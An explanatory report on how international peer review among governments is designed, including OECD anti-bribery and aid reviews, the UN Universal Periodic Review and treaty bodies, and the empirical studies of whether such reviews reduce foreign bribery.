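# Design features that make international peer review effective

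## What international peer review is and how a review runs

In international peer review, governments take turns examining one another's laws and conduct in a particular field, such as bribery, human rights or foreign aid. Each examination ends in recommendations, which the reviewed state may ignore without legal penalty. An international organisation usually hosts the process, and its permanent staff, the secretariat, organise the reviews and often draft the reports. States tend to choose this method when they have agreed on a common standard but do not want a court or an agency to impose it on them. Procedures differ considerably between fields in who does the examining, what the examiners may see, how much of the result the public can read and what happens afterwards. Those differences may explain why some reviews change what governments do and others have no effect.

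### Definition

The usual definition of peer review comes from Pagani (2002), in *Peer Review as a Tool for Co-operation and Change*, a study of working methods at the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich democracies). Pagani defines it as the "systematic examination and assessment of the performance of a state by other ...". It is meant to help the reviewed state make better policy, adopt good practice from elsewhere and meet established standards. Bao and Hall, in *Peer Review and the Global Anti-Corruption Conventions*, quote another passage, in which Pagani calls peer review non-adversarial and heavily dependent on trust among the states involved.

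Peer review differs from expert review in that states do the examining, rather than independent specialists or an organisation's own staff. The United Nations uses both in human rights. As the political scientist Valentina Carraro explains, committees of independent experts assess how states carry out the main UN human rights treaties, while in the Universal Periodic Review other governments do the assessing. In practice the two types overlap, because peer review teams often consist of civil servants who do similar work at home. A Norwegian prosecutor who reviews Spain's bribery laws, for example, is both Norway's representative and an expert. *Compliance through Collegiality* (Dimitropoulos, 2014) defines peer review as the monitoring of a country's practices by a team of staff from foreign agencies, under the auspices of an international organisation.

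An inspection is narrower than a peer review. Inspectors check a particular site or set of records for breaches of a rule, usually with a legal right of entry. Peer reviewers judge a government's broader performance and depend much more on what that government agrees to show them. A court settles a dispute and binds the parties, whereas a peer review report binds nobody. Bao and Hall, again following Pagani, stress that there is no superior body to impose punishment. Dimitropoulos treats peer review as a way of preventing disputes that relies on peer pressure and learning instead of sanctions and enforcement.

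Part of peer review's appeal is that the reviewer and the reviewed are equals. In an account for general readers, archived in 2009, the OECD pointed out that today's reviewers will be "in the hot seat" tomorrow, so no country feels singled out. But an official who expects the country under review to examine their own government next year has a reason to go easy on it.

### Origins and spread

International peer review grew out of the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Western Europe after the Second World War. In 1948 the recipients set up the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, the OECD's forerunner, to administer the money, which the United States gave on condition that they work together. Ikonomou and Pierre (2024), in *The OEEC and NATO Secretariats in the Early 1950s*, trace how that organisation's questionnaires and its scrutiny of national programmes passed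 to NATO, the Western military alliance, when rearmament began. NATO's Annual Review was strikingly similar to a modern review. The secretariat prepared a questionnaire early in the year, teams visited each capital to help governments fill it in, and staff analysed the national programmes and drafted a report. Each government went over the report in November, before ministers adopted military targets. However, American aid supported much of this early scrutiny, and most present-day reviews have no such funding behind them.

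The OECD took over from the older organisation in 1961 and has published its Economic Surveys of member countries ever since. A committee of OECD members now examines most member economies every two years. Other organisations copied the method. African governments created their own peer review of governance in 2003, which covers corruption among other subjects. The parties to the UN Convention against Corruption agreed at Doha in 2009 on a review of their own.

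Bao and Hall's account of the difficult Doha talks shows what states care about in peer review. One camp wanted "controlled" review, without on-site visits, published reports or a role for civil society. The other wanted "open" review with all three, which it considered necessary for finding out what countries were doing. The parties argued over these features and compromised, but few seem to have objected to peer review itself. New reviews are still appearing. Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Previews Peer Review Process for Global Minimum Tax Laws* (2026) described plans to check whether countries have correctly written the agreed minimum tax on companies into their laws.

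### The main regimes

Three of the reviews concern corruption. The OECD's Working Group on Bribery brings together the countries that have joined the 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention, which promise to punish their own companies and citizens for bribing foreign officials. *Monitoring International Instruments against Corruption* notes that the treaty itself commits them to "a programme of systematic follow-up". GRECO, the Group of States against Corruption, belongs to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, and reviews its members by theme. The UN anti-corruption review (the Implementation Review Mechanism) covers the parties to the UN convention, which include almost every state.

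The Universal Periodic Review examines the human rights record of each UN member in turn. It combines the state's own report, material from civil society and a public discussion in which other governments comment and ask questions (*State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review*, 2019). Carraro contrasts it with the treaty bodies, which are expert committees. Each committee monitors one treaty and questions only the states that have joined it.

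The Financial Action Task Force sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its members evaluate one another, and it publicly lists countries with serious gaps, which can frighten banks and investors. The International Monetary Fund examines the economic policies of all its members, normally once a year. Its own economists do this work, known as surveillance, so it counts as expert review. Aid donors review one another in the OECD's Development Assistance Committee.

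Aviation and nuclear power are the technical cases. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises the safety of its aviation industry. These audits are expert reviews that come close to inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) hosts meetings at which the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety discuss one another's national reports, and it sends teams of foreign specialists to countries that invite them. In the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), the peers are the companies that run nuclear power plants. They founded it after the Chernobyl accident, and their staff examine one another's plants.

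### One review from start to finish

The OECD's *DAC Peer Review Methodology, Updated 2023* (2023) requires every member of the Development Assistance Committee (DAC) both to undergo aid reviews and to serve as a reviewer. The committee usually completes five reviews a year.

Reviewers need a standard to measure a country against. The aid committee has approved a common framework that covers, among other things, a donor's policies, finances, management and partnerships, and reviewers also check the donor against earlier recommendations and other commitments. The OECD's environmental reviews instead judge each country by its own policy objectives, as Lehtonen notes in *OECD and harder governance* (2021). Governments may find this easier to accept, but it favours those that set unambitious objectives. Under the Anti-Bribery Convention, national laws may differ as long as they achieve comparable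 results, an approach lawyers call functional equivalence.

A year before a review, the secretariat agrees a timetable with the reviewed state and the reviewers. The secretariat chooses the two reviewing countries, although a regime could instead select them by lot or let the reviewed state choose. For Italy's review, Germany and Iceland each supplied two officials, who worked with OECD staff between June and November 2025.

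**Self-assessment.** The reviewed state then uses a standard template to describe its own strengths, weaknesses and progress on past recommendations. Every regime has to decide how far to rely on this account. The aid committee also consults organisations that work with the donor. For Italy's review, 24 partners sent written assessments or other input.

In the desk study, staff and reviewers compare these documents with statistics and other material, then propose three to five areas to concentrate on. A short agenda lets them examine each area in more depth, but the reviewed state has to agree to it and could use that power to steer the review away from an embarrassing subject.

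For the on-site visit, the team normally spends four or five days with the ministry or agency in charge of aid, and also meets auditors, members of parliament, companies and campaigners. It then spends three to five days in a country that receives the aid, chosen by the team from at least three candidates that the donor offers. Italy's reviewers chose Ethiopia, and consulted 113 organisations and outside stakeholders over the whole review. The donor arranges the meetings, which gives it some influence over whom the reviewers hear. Bao and Hall report that, among other regimes, visits are compulsory under the Anti-Bribery Convention and optional in the UN anti-corruption review.

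At the drafting stage, OECD staff write the report in consultation with the reviewers. The reviewed state checks the facts, and its senior managers discuss the main findings before the team drafts its recommendations. Whoever writes the draft has a good deal of power, and so does a government that can use a correction of fact to soften a conclusion.

**Plenary discussion.** All committee members get access to the draft three weeks before a half-day meeting in Paris. Italy's meeting was on 12 March 2026. The reviewers present their findings, and other members question the reviewed state's delegation, which is usually led by a politician. Under the rules, the state should raise any disagreement with the recommendations at this meeting, so that other members can judge whether the objection is legitimate. They can't do this if the state is allowed to bargain privately with the secretariat instead.

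**Adoption.** After an editing session, the committee approves the text in writing. It approved the recommendations to Italy on 18 March, six days after the meeting. The most important feature of this stage is whether the reviewed state has a veto. It has none in the Working Group on Bribery, which adopts reports by "consensus minus one", meaning that every member except the reviewed state must agree. The Universal Periodic Review's report collects individual states' recommendations and the reviewed state's own commitments, and the UN Human Rights Council adopts it in plenary, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The review does not aim for a single agreed verdict.

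The OECD publishes the full report of each aid review, but it publishes the reviewed state's self-assessment only if that state consents. Other organisations publish less. The UN publishes executive summaries of its anti-corruption reviews and lets each country decide whether to release the full report, according to the UNCAC Coalition (2026), a network of civil society groups.

**Follow-up.** Within six months the donor should say in writing what it intends to do about each recommendation. Two to three years after the plenary, a senior OECD official holds a day of meetings with the government and others to see what the government has done. The rules describe both steps as "highly encouraged", so a government can decline them. Regimes differ in whether they make such steps compulsory and how soon they hold the next full review.

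### How a report without sanctions could change conduct

A report that nobody can enforce might still work by supplying information, creating pressure or teaching. These three routes correspond only loosely to the three broad theories that scholars of international law have developed to explain why states keep their promises, known as the enforcement, management and constructivist theories.

On the enforcement view, a government complies when it loses less by complying than by breaking the rule. Information matters because a government loses little by breaking a rule if nobody notices. For example, if a country prosecutes its exporters for paying bribes abroad, they may lose contracts to rivals whose governments tolerate bribery. If regular reviews reveal which governments prosecute, those that enforce the rule can be more confident that others are doing their share, and those that don't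 will find it harder to hide. The other two routes also depend on information, since nobody can press a government about a failure, or learn from its success, without hearing about it.

Pressure makes it harder for a government to do nothing. Peer pressure comes from other states' officials, often in closed meetings, and falls first on the delegates in the room. They may feel it keenly, while the finance ministry at home may not feel it at all. Public pressure comes from the press, voters, firms and campaigners. It reaches the government as a whole, but only if findings are published and somebody cares about the subject.

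Comley (2019), in *Peer review in the context of regional integration*, a paper on the Australian Treasury's website, argues that peer pressure rarely works unless a country comes to see the policy as in its own interest, and that durable reviews concentrate on mutual learning and support. This may apply less to bribery or money laundering, because Comley is writing about economic policy, where governments often have no treaty obligation to meet. Pressure can also serve a government's own interests, and some of it can start inside that government. According to the OECD's general account, recommendations can help a government win support at home for difficult measures, and Lehtonen notes that national officials sometimes ask reviewers for sharp recommendations on chosen topics because they want backing for their own views.

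Management theorists favour learning as the remedy for breaches. They think most breaches are not deliberate but happen because states lack money or trained staff, or are unsure what a vaguely worded treaty requires. Punishing states for this achieves little, but a reviewer who has solved the same problem at home can help. Constructivists describe a deeper kind of learning, in which officials who meet year after year can come to share an idea of proper conduct. They hold that states follow rules they regard as legitimate. Delegates persuaded in this way want to comply, while pressure may only make them want the criticism to stop.

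The aid committee's rules call for both accountability and learning, which can conflict. Lehtonen warns that more "blaming and shaming" could alienate the reviewed government and turn a frank discussion into a negotiation, with delegates bound by instructions from their capitals. The balance varies even within the OECD. *Peer reviews* (2023), a chapter in *The Elgar Companion to the OECD*, compares three OECD reviews and finds that they rely on different routes and give different weight to staff, peers and the reviewed state.

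A review can also be designed in a way that has little effect by any route. Conzelmann (2022) makes roughly this criticism of the rule of law review that EU governments conduct among themselves in the Council, where their ministers meet. The procedure allows little time and makes little public. It also produces no clear recommendations for individual countries, so ministers and journalists have nothing specific to hold a government to.

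## How researchers test whether a review changed anything

People who disagree about whether a review worked are often looking at different results. The reviewed state may only have accepted a recommendation, or it may have implemented it by adopting the law or rule it calls for. Compliance means that officials and firms follow that law, and an effect means that the underlying problem gets smaller. Raustiala also distinguishes implementation, compliance and effectiveness in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (2014) uses a different test and calls a law effective if it has changed a state's behaviour. By that definition, a treaty has no effect on a state that already behaved as it requires, even though that state complies perfectly.

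### From acceptance to effect

Suppose reviewers recommend that a country make companies liable for bribes their staff pay abroad. The government can easily accept the recommendation, and it may do so because it had already planned the change. Acceptance rates also go up if reviewers ask for less.

Implementation is easier to check because anyone can read a statute, but a statute may go unenforced. Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, note that every party to the Anti-Bribery Convention had passed a law against foreign bribery. Yet in 2013 the OECD's Secretary-General conceded that more than half had done little or nothing to enforce it.

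Prosecutions are the usual measure of compliance, but they are hard to interpret. If a country brings more cases, its prosecutors may be working harder or its companies may be paying more bribes. Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, point out that a government can do everything the treaty requires while its companies keep bribing. Companies may also stop bribing even though their own government does nothing, because they fear prosecutors in the United States.

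The treaty is meant to reduce bribery, but this effect is the hardest to observe because both parties to a bribe want to hide it. Even if the firms under scrutiny do pay fewer bribes, total bribery may not have fallen, because other firms may have started paying them instead.

### Why it is hard to credit the review

States choose whether to join a regime, and those that join differ from those that stay out. The original parties to the Anti-Bribery Convention were among the richest and most democratic countries, and accounted for 63.9% of global exports and 85.1% of overseas direct investment. If their firms bribe less than firms elsewhere, wealth or democracy may be the reason, rather than the convention. Crippa and colleagues think this matters less than it seems, because joining at first committed governments to little more than passing a law.

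A reform that follows a review may already have been on its way. In Jensen and Malesky's data, for example, the share of British firms paying bribes when they set up in Vietnam dropped from 45% before 2010 to 24% afterwards. They link the drop to the UK Bribery Act, and the Act to Britain's commitments under the convention. But Parliament passed the Act in 2010, when a new round of OECD reviews was only just starting, so that round is unlikely to have prompted it, though earlier reviews may have.

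Several organizations can review the same country on similar issues, which makes it hard for researchers to tell which review led to a new law. The OECD's 2009 procedure for bribery reviews lists the Council of Europe, the UN, the Organization of American States and the Financial Action Task Force as bodies with overlapping goals. It says staff should avoid sending a country several teams or questionnaires at once. Spacing the reviews out spares officials some work but doesn't solve the researchers' problem.

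A manager whose home country has begun to prosecute foreign bribery has more reason to avoid bribes, but also more reason to lie about them or refuse to answer questions about them. Jensen and Malesky found that when a survey asked firms directly whether businesses like theirs had to make unofficial payments, the share of firms from convention countries that declined to answer rose from about 26% before the 2010 reviews to 33% afterwards. In an ordinary survey, some of those refusals would have looked like a decline in bribery.

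### What different kinds of evidence can show

Perception surveys are cheap and cover many countries. Some measure how corrupt business people or experts think a country is, and others (discussed in a later section) collect the opinions of officials who take part in reviews. These surveys can show whether a review has a good reputation and how participants think it works, but not whether it changed conduct. Beliefs about corruption may lag behind the facts or follow the latest scandal, and participants have reasons to think well of a process they give time to.

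Counting the recommendations carried out comes closer to measuring what governments do, and it lets a secretariat track one country over time. Counts are less useful for comparing regimes, because a regime will score well if its recommendations are easy or if it accepts governments' own accounts of their progress. Counts also leave out the most important comparison, with how much the government would have done without a review.

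Causal designs usually compare those under review with a group the review did not affect. They need data from before and after the review, and a comparison group in similar circumstances. Few review regimes offer either. Nearly every state takes part in the Universal Periodic Review, for example, so there is hardly any comparison group. Foreign bribery is unusually suitable because firms from countries inside and outside the convention compete in the same markets. The best evidence that a review changes behaviour therefore comes from one unusual regime, and may not apply to others.

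### Foreign firms in Vietnam

Jensen and Malesky's study is the strongest single test. They looked at what happened to bribery by foreign companies in Vietnam after 2010, when the Working Group on Bribery began Phase 3, its round of reviews focused on enforcement. Vietnam had not joined the convention, but about 59% of its foreign investors were "covered" firms, meaning they came from countries that had joined, chiefly Japan and South Korea. The remaining "uncovered" firms came mostly from Taiwan, China and Singapore.

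The researchers first needed honest answers about bribery, so they used a list experiment. A large annual survey of businesses randomly split foreign firms into two groups. One group saw three harmless ways to speed up registration: following the procedures on a website, hiring a local consulting or law firm, and looking for a domestic partner that had already registered. The other group saw the same list plus a fourth item, paying an informal charge. Managers reported only how many of the activities their firm had used, not which ones, so that they could answer without admitting to bribery.

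Because firms received one of the two lists at random, any difference between the groups' averages must come from the extra item. Firms with the short list reported 1.629 activities on average, and firms with the long list reported 1.882. The difference of 0.253 means about 25.3% of foreign firms had paid a bribe to register. A similar list about government contracts put the share of bidders paying kickbacks at 19.3%. Fewer firms skipped the list question than the direct one, and covered firms did not become more likely to skip it after 2010.

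The next step was to compare changes over time, a method known as difference-in-differences. Covered and uncovered firms may differ in all sorts of lasting ways, such as the business culture at home. If those differences stay constant, they cancel out when one compares how much each group *changed*. Jensen and Malesky divided firms by whether they had entered Vietnam before 2010 or later. Their simplest model, which makes no adjustment for other factors, gives these shares of firms paying a bribe at entry:

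| | Entered before 2010 | Entered from 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered firms | 30.0% | 23.0% | −7.0 points |
| Uncovered firms | 21.7% | 26.7% | +5.0 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −12.0 points |

Bribery fell by 7 points among covered firms and rose by 5 points among uncovered firms. Researchers using this method estimate that the reviews reduced bribery by 12 points, assuming that it would also have risen by 5 points among covered firms without the reviews. A before-and-after comparison of covered firms alone would give an estimate of 7 points.

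Jensen and Malesky's preferred model also adjusts for the survey year, the industry and firm characteristics such as size. The estimate grows to 19.3 points, which matches the procurement figure only by coincidence. This is the "nearly twenty percentage points" of their headline finding. Most of the estimated effect is an increase that covered firms avoided, since in this model bribery by uncovered firms rose by 14.4 points and bribery by covered firms fell by only about 5. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error running from roughly 5 to 34 points, though most of the alternative models also give a sizeable effect. A narrower comparison of Japanese and South Korean firms with Taiwanese and Singaporean ones, whose home economies are fairly similar, gives 21 points.

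Jensen and Malesky then separated covered firms by whether their home country had investigated or punished any foreign bribery in the previous year, which is a low bar for "active" enforcement. Among firms from countries that had, bribery fell by 22.5 points relative to uncovered firms, or about 8 points in absolute terms. Among firms from the other countries, bribery did not change, while their uncovered rivals paid more. Jensen and Malesky conclude that fear of a bad reputation can hold bribery steady, but only a real risk of punishment reduces it. This is plausible, but the data support it only weakly. Bribery among firms from non-enforcing countries still fell by 13.9 points relative to uncovered firms, and the margins of error are so wide that the two groups may not truly differ.

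The result for government contracts is inconclusive. Covered firms were about 14 percentage points less likely than uncovered ones to pay kickbacks, but the survey questions were only about the past year. There is therefore no figure from before Phase 3, and the gap may have already existed then. Few foreign firms in Vietnam bid for government work, and the finding loses statistical significance in some versions of the model.

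Another limit is that the list includes hiring a consultant or law firm as a harmless activity, though some firms use such intermediaries to pass on bribes. Jensen and Malesky included this item deliberately, and acknowledge that they measure only bribes that firms pay directly. If covered firms responded to the reviews by paying bribes through a middleman instead, the study would record an improvement.

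### Leakage to competitors

The rise in bribery among uncovered firms surprised Jensen and Malesky. They had included those firms as a comparison group, and assumed that their conduct showed the general trend in Vietnam, where foreign investment had boomed after the country joined the World Trade Organization. But uncovered firms may instead have bribed more because covered firms were bribing less.

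*“Leakage” in International Regulatory Regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen. Firms decide whether to enter a market and whether to bribe their way in, and each firm's profit shrinks as more firms enter. A treaty that makes bribery riskier for some firms keeps a few of them out. That leaves more profit for firms outside the treaty, so they have more to gain from bribing. Firms covered by the treaty can also subcontract the bribe. Chapman and colleagues found signs of both responses in the Vietnamese surveys.

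Leakage complicates both policy and measurement. The Duke Center for International Development's *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, a summary of this research, describes the rise in bribery among uncovered firms as large enough to cancel out the fall among covered ones. Jensen and Malesky's preferred model also suggests this, but their unadjusted figures show a slight overall fall when weighted by the two groups' shares of foreign investors. Difference-in-differences also assumes that the reviews did not affect the comparison group. If the reviews themselves pushed up bribery by uncovered firms, the 19.3-point estimate combines an improvement in one group with a deterioration in the other, and overstates what the reviews achieved.

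### Cross-border cases around the world

Vietnam is also only one country, and covered and uncovered firms compete hard there. Crippa and colleagues therefore compiled 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery from around the world between 2000 and 2019. If every case is counted, a country that starts prosecuting its own companies will seem to have become more corrupt, so they used only the 658 cases that first came to light outside the company's home country. These surfaced either where the official took the bribe or in a third country, most often the United States.

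They then followed 195 countries and territories year by year and compared those that had entered Phase 3 with those that had not. Before entry, the two groups moved roughly in parallel. A gap appeared about two years after entry and persisted from the fourth year. By the sixth year, the annual number of cases per covered country had fallen by about one relative to the others. Covered countries had averaged 0.74 cases a year before Phase 3, so the estimated fall is 135%. It can exceed 100% because it measures a change in the gap between the two groups, and some of that change can come from a rise in cases among uncovered firms. For this reason, Crippa and colleagues do not treat it as a direct measure of how the reviews affected covered firms.

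Two checks strengthen the case that something changed with Phase 3. The researchers ran the same test using each country's entry into Phase 2 and found no change. They also compared countries in Phase 3 only with convention members still waiting for it, which excluded states that never joined. The pattern was similar, but they advise against relying on this result because it covers only 40 countries.

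The way they count cases could still overstate the fall in bribery. Enforcement by convention members nearly doubled after they entered Phase 3, from 355 cases in the five years before to 674 in the five years after. If prosecutors in a company's home country now get to some cases before anyone abroad does, those cases drop out of the count even though the company paid the bribe.

To separate compliance from leakage, Crippa and colleagues measured how strongly covered and uncovered firms compete in each foreign market, using the similarity of countries' exports and their share of the market. Where the two groups sell different things, an uncovered firm gains little when a covered one stops bribing, so any change there should be pure compliance. They sorted markets into thirds by the strength of competition and expressed each estimate as a percentage of the average number of cases:

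| Competition with uncovered firms | Change in the gap | Part read as compliance | Part read as leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −100% | −100% | none |
| Medium | −143% | −100% | +43% |
| High | −286% | −100% | +186% |

By this calculation, uncovered firms in the most competitive markets added nearly twice as many cases as covered firms cut. This holds only if covered firms cut their bribery by the same amount everywhere. But they may have paid more bribes in competitive markets to begin with, and so had more to cut. In that case, compliance appears in the table as leakage.

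The paper's own checks also give reasons for caution. When Crippa and colleagues leave out cases that American authorities brought first, the link between competition and the size of the effect shrinks to about a fifth of its original size and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. When they split markets into more and less competitive halves and follow them over time, they find no significant fall in the less competitive half, where pure compliance should show up. Their evidence that the gap between covered and uncovered firms changed is therefore stronger than their evidence about how much of the change was leakage.

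### What changed in Phase 3

Both studies treat Phase 3 as a single event, but it changed several things at once, and sources disagree about which were new. On-site visits were already part of Phase 2. The OECD's *Procedure for Self- And Mutual Evaluation of Implementation of the Convention* (1999) provided for them, and the OECD describes them as lasting about a week. In Phase 3, which began in 2010, they normally lasted three days. Jensen and Malesky nonetheless present on-site reviews as part of what set Phase 3 apart. If the visits had been new, they would be a leading candidate to explain the effect.

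The reviewed state could not block its report in either Phase 2 or Phase 3, and the OECD put the reports of both phases on its website. According to the OECD's 2009 procedure, the main change in Phase 3 was the subject of the reviews, which now concentrated on enforcement results, weaknesses that reviewers had found in Phase 2 and changes to the law. Phase 3 also began a permanent cycle of reviews, with a timetable that governments and firms could see years ahead. Reviewers had a new standard to apply, because the OECD had adopted stronger recommendations on foreign bribery in 2009. Every country still had to report in writing within two years, but it now gave an earlier oral report only if the group asked for one.

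In their Vietnam study, Jensen and Malesky count every firm that entered from 2010 onwards as exposed to Phase 3, although some home countries did not face their review until years later. They argue that the published timetable was enough to warn firms. If so, their estimate combines the effect of expecting a review with the effects of everything else that changed around 2010, including the British Act and the growth in prosecutions. Crippa and colleagues use each country's own date of entry, which helps account for events that affected all countries at once, but they still can't separate the effect of the focus on enforcement from the effects of the new standard or the follow-up rules.

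Comparing the phases tentatively suggests that visits, public reports and the absence of a veto were not enough by themselves to change what companies did. Phase 2 already combined all three, and Crippa and colleagues detected no fall in bribery when countries entered it. Those features may well be necessary, though, and Phase 3 may have built on what Phase 2 had uncovered.

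## Who reviews: other states, secretariat staff or independent experts

In both Phase 2 and Phase 3, officials from other member countries carried out the Working Group on Bribery's reviews with support from OECD staff. Comparing the phases therefore can't show whether the choice of reviewer matters. The UN's human rights reviews allow a better comparison, because states conduct one and independent experts conduct another. In foreign aid, researchers have traced how the OECD picked its reviewers over almost sixty years. Most of the evidence from human rights and aid concerns participants' opinions and governments' promises, so it reveals less about conduct than the bribery studies do.

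### Three models and a hybrid

The Universal Periodic Review comes closest to review by states alone. The reviewed state has 70 minutes of the three-and-a-half-hour discussion, and all other governments share the remaining 140. Any UN member may speak, for a few minutes at most, and each recommendation belongs only to the country that made it. Three states drawn by lot compile the outcome report. The UN secretariat mainly adds information from other sources to the state's own report.

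The treaty bodies use independent experts but follow a similar procedure. Both reviews start from a self-assessment and extra material compiled by UN staff, and both end in recommendations (Carraro 2019, *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights*). The experts, however, agree on their recommendations by consensus and issue them as a committee, so no recommendation comes from an individual country.

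The International Monetary Fund uses its own staff as reviewers. A team of its economists visits the country, meets with the finance ministry and the central bank, and writes the report. Other governments take part only at the end, when their representatives on the Fund's Executive Board discuss the report.

The distinction between peer and expert review is less clear in nuclear safety. When a country invites the IAEA to review its nuclear regulator, the agency assembles a team of senior regulators from other countries, and IAEA staff coordinate the work. These reviewers do the same job at home as the people they question, but this counts as expert review because they serve as members of an IAEA team, not as delegates of their governments.

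Most OECD reviews are hybrids in which states act as examiners and the secretariat drafts the report. In the aid reviews, OECD staff are responsible for developing and maintaining the method, in consultation with member states. Karen Jorgensen, then head of the unit responsible, told Robin Davies in a 2012 interview that the head of the unit usually led the staff team in person. Iannantuoni, Dietrich and Reinsberg (2022), in *Who Reviews Whom, Where and Why?*, report that the examiners give the staff their notes from the visits and comment on the draft only where necessary.

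Staff therefore have more influence than the word "peer" suggests. Jorgensen had overseen or taken part in about thirty reviews in six years. A member country examines about once every three years, since there are five reviews a year with two examiners each, and it may well send different officials each time. The examiners make the report a judgement by fellow donors, but it is the staff who remember what the committee told the last ten countries.

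### How regimes pick, pay and vet reviewers

In the Universal Periodic Review, states choose for themselves whether to review another country. Speaking time is short, so a government that expects criticism can ask friendly states to sign up and fill some of the time with praise. A country doesn't need a good human rights record to take part. North Korea is reviewed and also reviews other states, and its praise and criticism depend mainly on how close it is to them politically.

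Governments also help choose independent experts, because the parties to each human rights treaty nominate and elect the committee that monitors it. A government could nominate a loyal former official. Carraro finds that political relations affect these committees' work too, though much less than they affect review by states. The IMF's management assigns its own staff to reviews, and the IAEA recruits its teams from agencies willing to lend people.

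Reviewers' pay also depends on which type they are. Diplomats and aid examiners stay on their own governments' payrolls. Treaty body members receive travel costs and a daily allowance but no salary, so most of them need another job. Regulators on an IAEA mission usually keep their home salaries. The IMF pays its own economists, and under its founding treaty they owe their duty entirely to the Fund. A permanent staff is more independent of any one government but costs the organisation far more than borrowed officials do. Borrowed officials also bring recent experience of the job, if their agencies can spare them.

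Checks for conflicts of interest tend to cover only the obvious cases. Treaty body members take no part when their committee examines their own country. In the aid reviews, according to Iannantuoni and colleagues, the secretariat avoids choosing examiners who are busy with another review or sending the same examiner to the same donor twice in a row. EU member states may not examine the EU's aid programme. None of these rules excludes close allies, and a rule that did would leave few examiners in an organisation made up mostly of friendly states.

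### Politics in the choice of aid reviewers

The OECD's aid committee works by consensus, so a member could object to the examiners the secretariat proposed and press for friendlier ones. Iannantuoni and colleagues looked for signs of this in 516 reviews between 1962 and 2020. For each review, they listed every pair of countries that could have served as examiners, on average more than 160, and tested what distinguished the pair that did. They tested official criteria, such as being similar in size to the reviewed donor or sharing its language, and political features, including how similarly the countries voted at the UN, the party leanings of their governments and their views on the role of markets in public services.

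Pairs of examiners were more likely to serve if at least one was about the same size as the reviewed donor, as the guidelines intend. Political similarity made no consistent difference. The researchers found only two exceptions over the whole period to the rule that EU countries do not examine the EU. They conclude that the secretariat largely kept politics out of the choice of examiners, and the published version of the study (2024) reaches the same conclusion.

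The study gives good reason to doubt that donors regularly got their allies as examiners, but it is weaker evidence that staff followed the official criteria. In a test of all the features together, size was the only official criterion that clearly mattered. Together, the features explained about 0.1 percent of the variation in which pair served. A low figure is expected when only one pair in 160 can be chosen, but most of the choice remains unexplained, and ordinary matters such as who was available at the time may account for much of it.

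Reviewed donors had more influence over where the reviewers went. The donor proposes the candidates, as in Italy's review, and the team picks from that list. Iannantuoni and colleagues examined 116 reviews from 1996 to 2020, in which reviewers made 177 assessments of the donor's work in a particular recipient country, nearly always by visiting it. Countries that received a large share of the donor's aid were more likely to be visited, as the guidelines call for. But the donor's former colonies were also about four percentage points more likely to be visited than other countries that received similar amounts of aid, a large difference given that reviewers chose only about one in eighty of the possible countries.

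A donor may steer reviewers towards a former colony because it expects its programme there to look good. It may also have its largest offices and longest record there, which would make the visit more useful. The researchers did not test whether such visits lead to more favourable reports. They found that reviewers often went to Ghana, Mozambique and Tanzania but rarely or never to Afghanistan, India and Iraq, although these last three were among the largest recipients of donors' combined aid. The researchers think reviewers preferred places with long-running development programmes to those where aid served strategic purposes or responded to a crisis. Reviewers therefore seldom saw some of the most expensive programmes, and probably some of the most troubled.

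Secretariat staff can also be impartial more easily in the aid committee, because its members are mostly rich democracies that agree on a good deal and a critical aid review rarely threatens a government. Iannantuoni and colleagues caution that staff may come under more pressure in fields where members disagree about the standards.

### States and experts compared

Carraro's study is the closest comparison of two models. Carraro conducted forty interviews and an online survey with people directly involved in the Universal Periodic Review or the treaty bodies. For the former these were diplomats, who act as reviewers and reviewed in turn. For the latter they were diplomats whose countries had been reviewed and the experts who had reviewed them. The survey asked how far each review achieved several goals. The table shows how many respondents answered "to a large extent" or "completely":

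| Goal | Universal Periodic Review (states) | Treaty bodies (experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Peer pressure | A majority | Not asked |
| Public pressure | A majority, slightly smaller | Over a third |
| Learning | Over 40% | A majority |
| Accurate picture of the country | Half | A large majority |
| Practicable recommendations | A majority | A larger majority |

The interviews help explain the differences. Several diplomats said it is hard to reject a recommendation with a country's name printed after it. One said it is easier to reject an expert's recommendation, because behind a state's "it is Germany, it is the USA". A government that accepts a state's recommendation is in effect making a promise to another government. It must also report back at its next review, in front of colleagues who will remember. Interviewees added that campaigners find it easier to press a government over the Universal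 Periodic Review, because anyone can look up which recommendations it accepted.

The same politics makes the results less accurate. One interviewee thought that if the names were removed from the reports on Finland and China, readers could tell which country respected human rights more from the treaty bodies' conclusions, but not from the Universal Periodic Review's. Another said reviewers will both praise and criticise the same country. Interviewees attributed this partly to political motives and partly to reviewers who did not know the country well.

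States also tend to ask for little. Carraro sorted the 46,584 recommendations that states had made by May 2016, using a database kept by UPR Info, a Geneva organisation that follows the review. Only 34% called for specific action, while 41% asked for minimal or general action and 25% asked the state to continue or consider an action. The treaty bodies' recommendations are much more detailed, but many interviewees found them unrealistic. Diplomats complained of experts who held poor countries to an ideal that no government could reach by the next review.

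These results are less comparable than they appear in the table. Carraro asked only people involved in the Universal Periodic Review about peer pressure, so the claim that states are better at exerting it depends on the interviews. Carraro also worded the questions about learning differently, asking whether the Universal Periodic Review led to "mutual learning" but only whether a treaty body led to "learning", which is easier to achieve.

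More seriously, the experts were rating their own committees. In Carraro's breakdown of the answers about practicable recommendations, 77% of committee members rated the treaty bodies highly, compared with 53% of diplomats. A modest majority of diplomats also rated the Universal Periodic Review highly on this, so the treaty bodies' lead may disappear when only diplomats are counted. Their lead on accuracy is larger and fits what interviewees said, but some of it may also come from the experts' good opinion of their own work.

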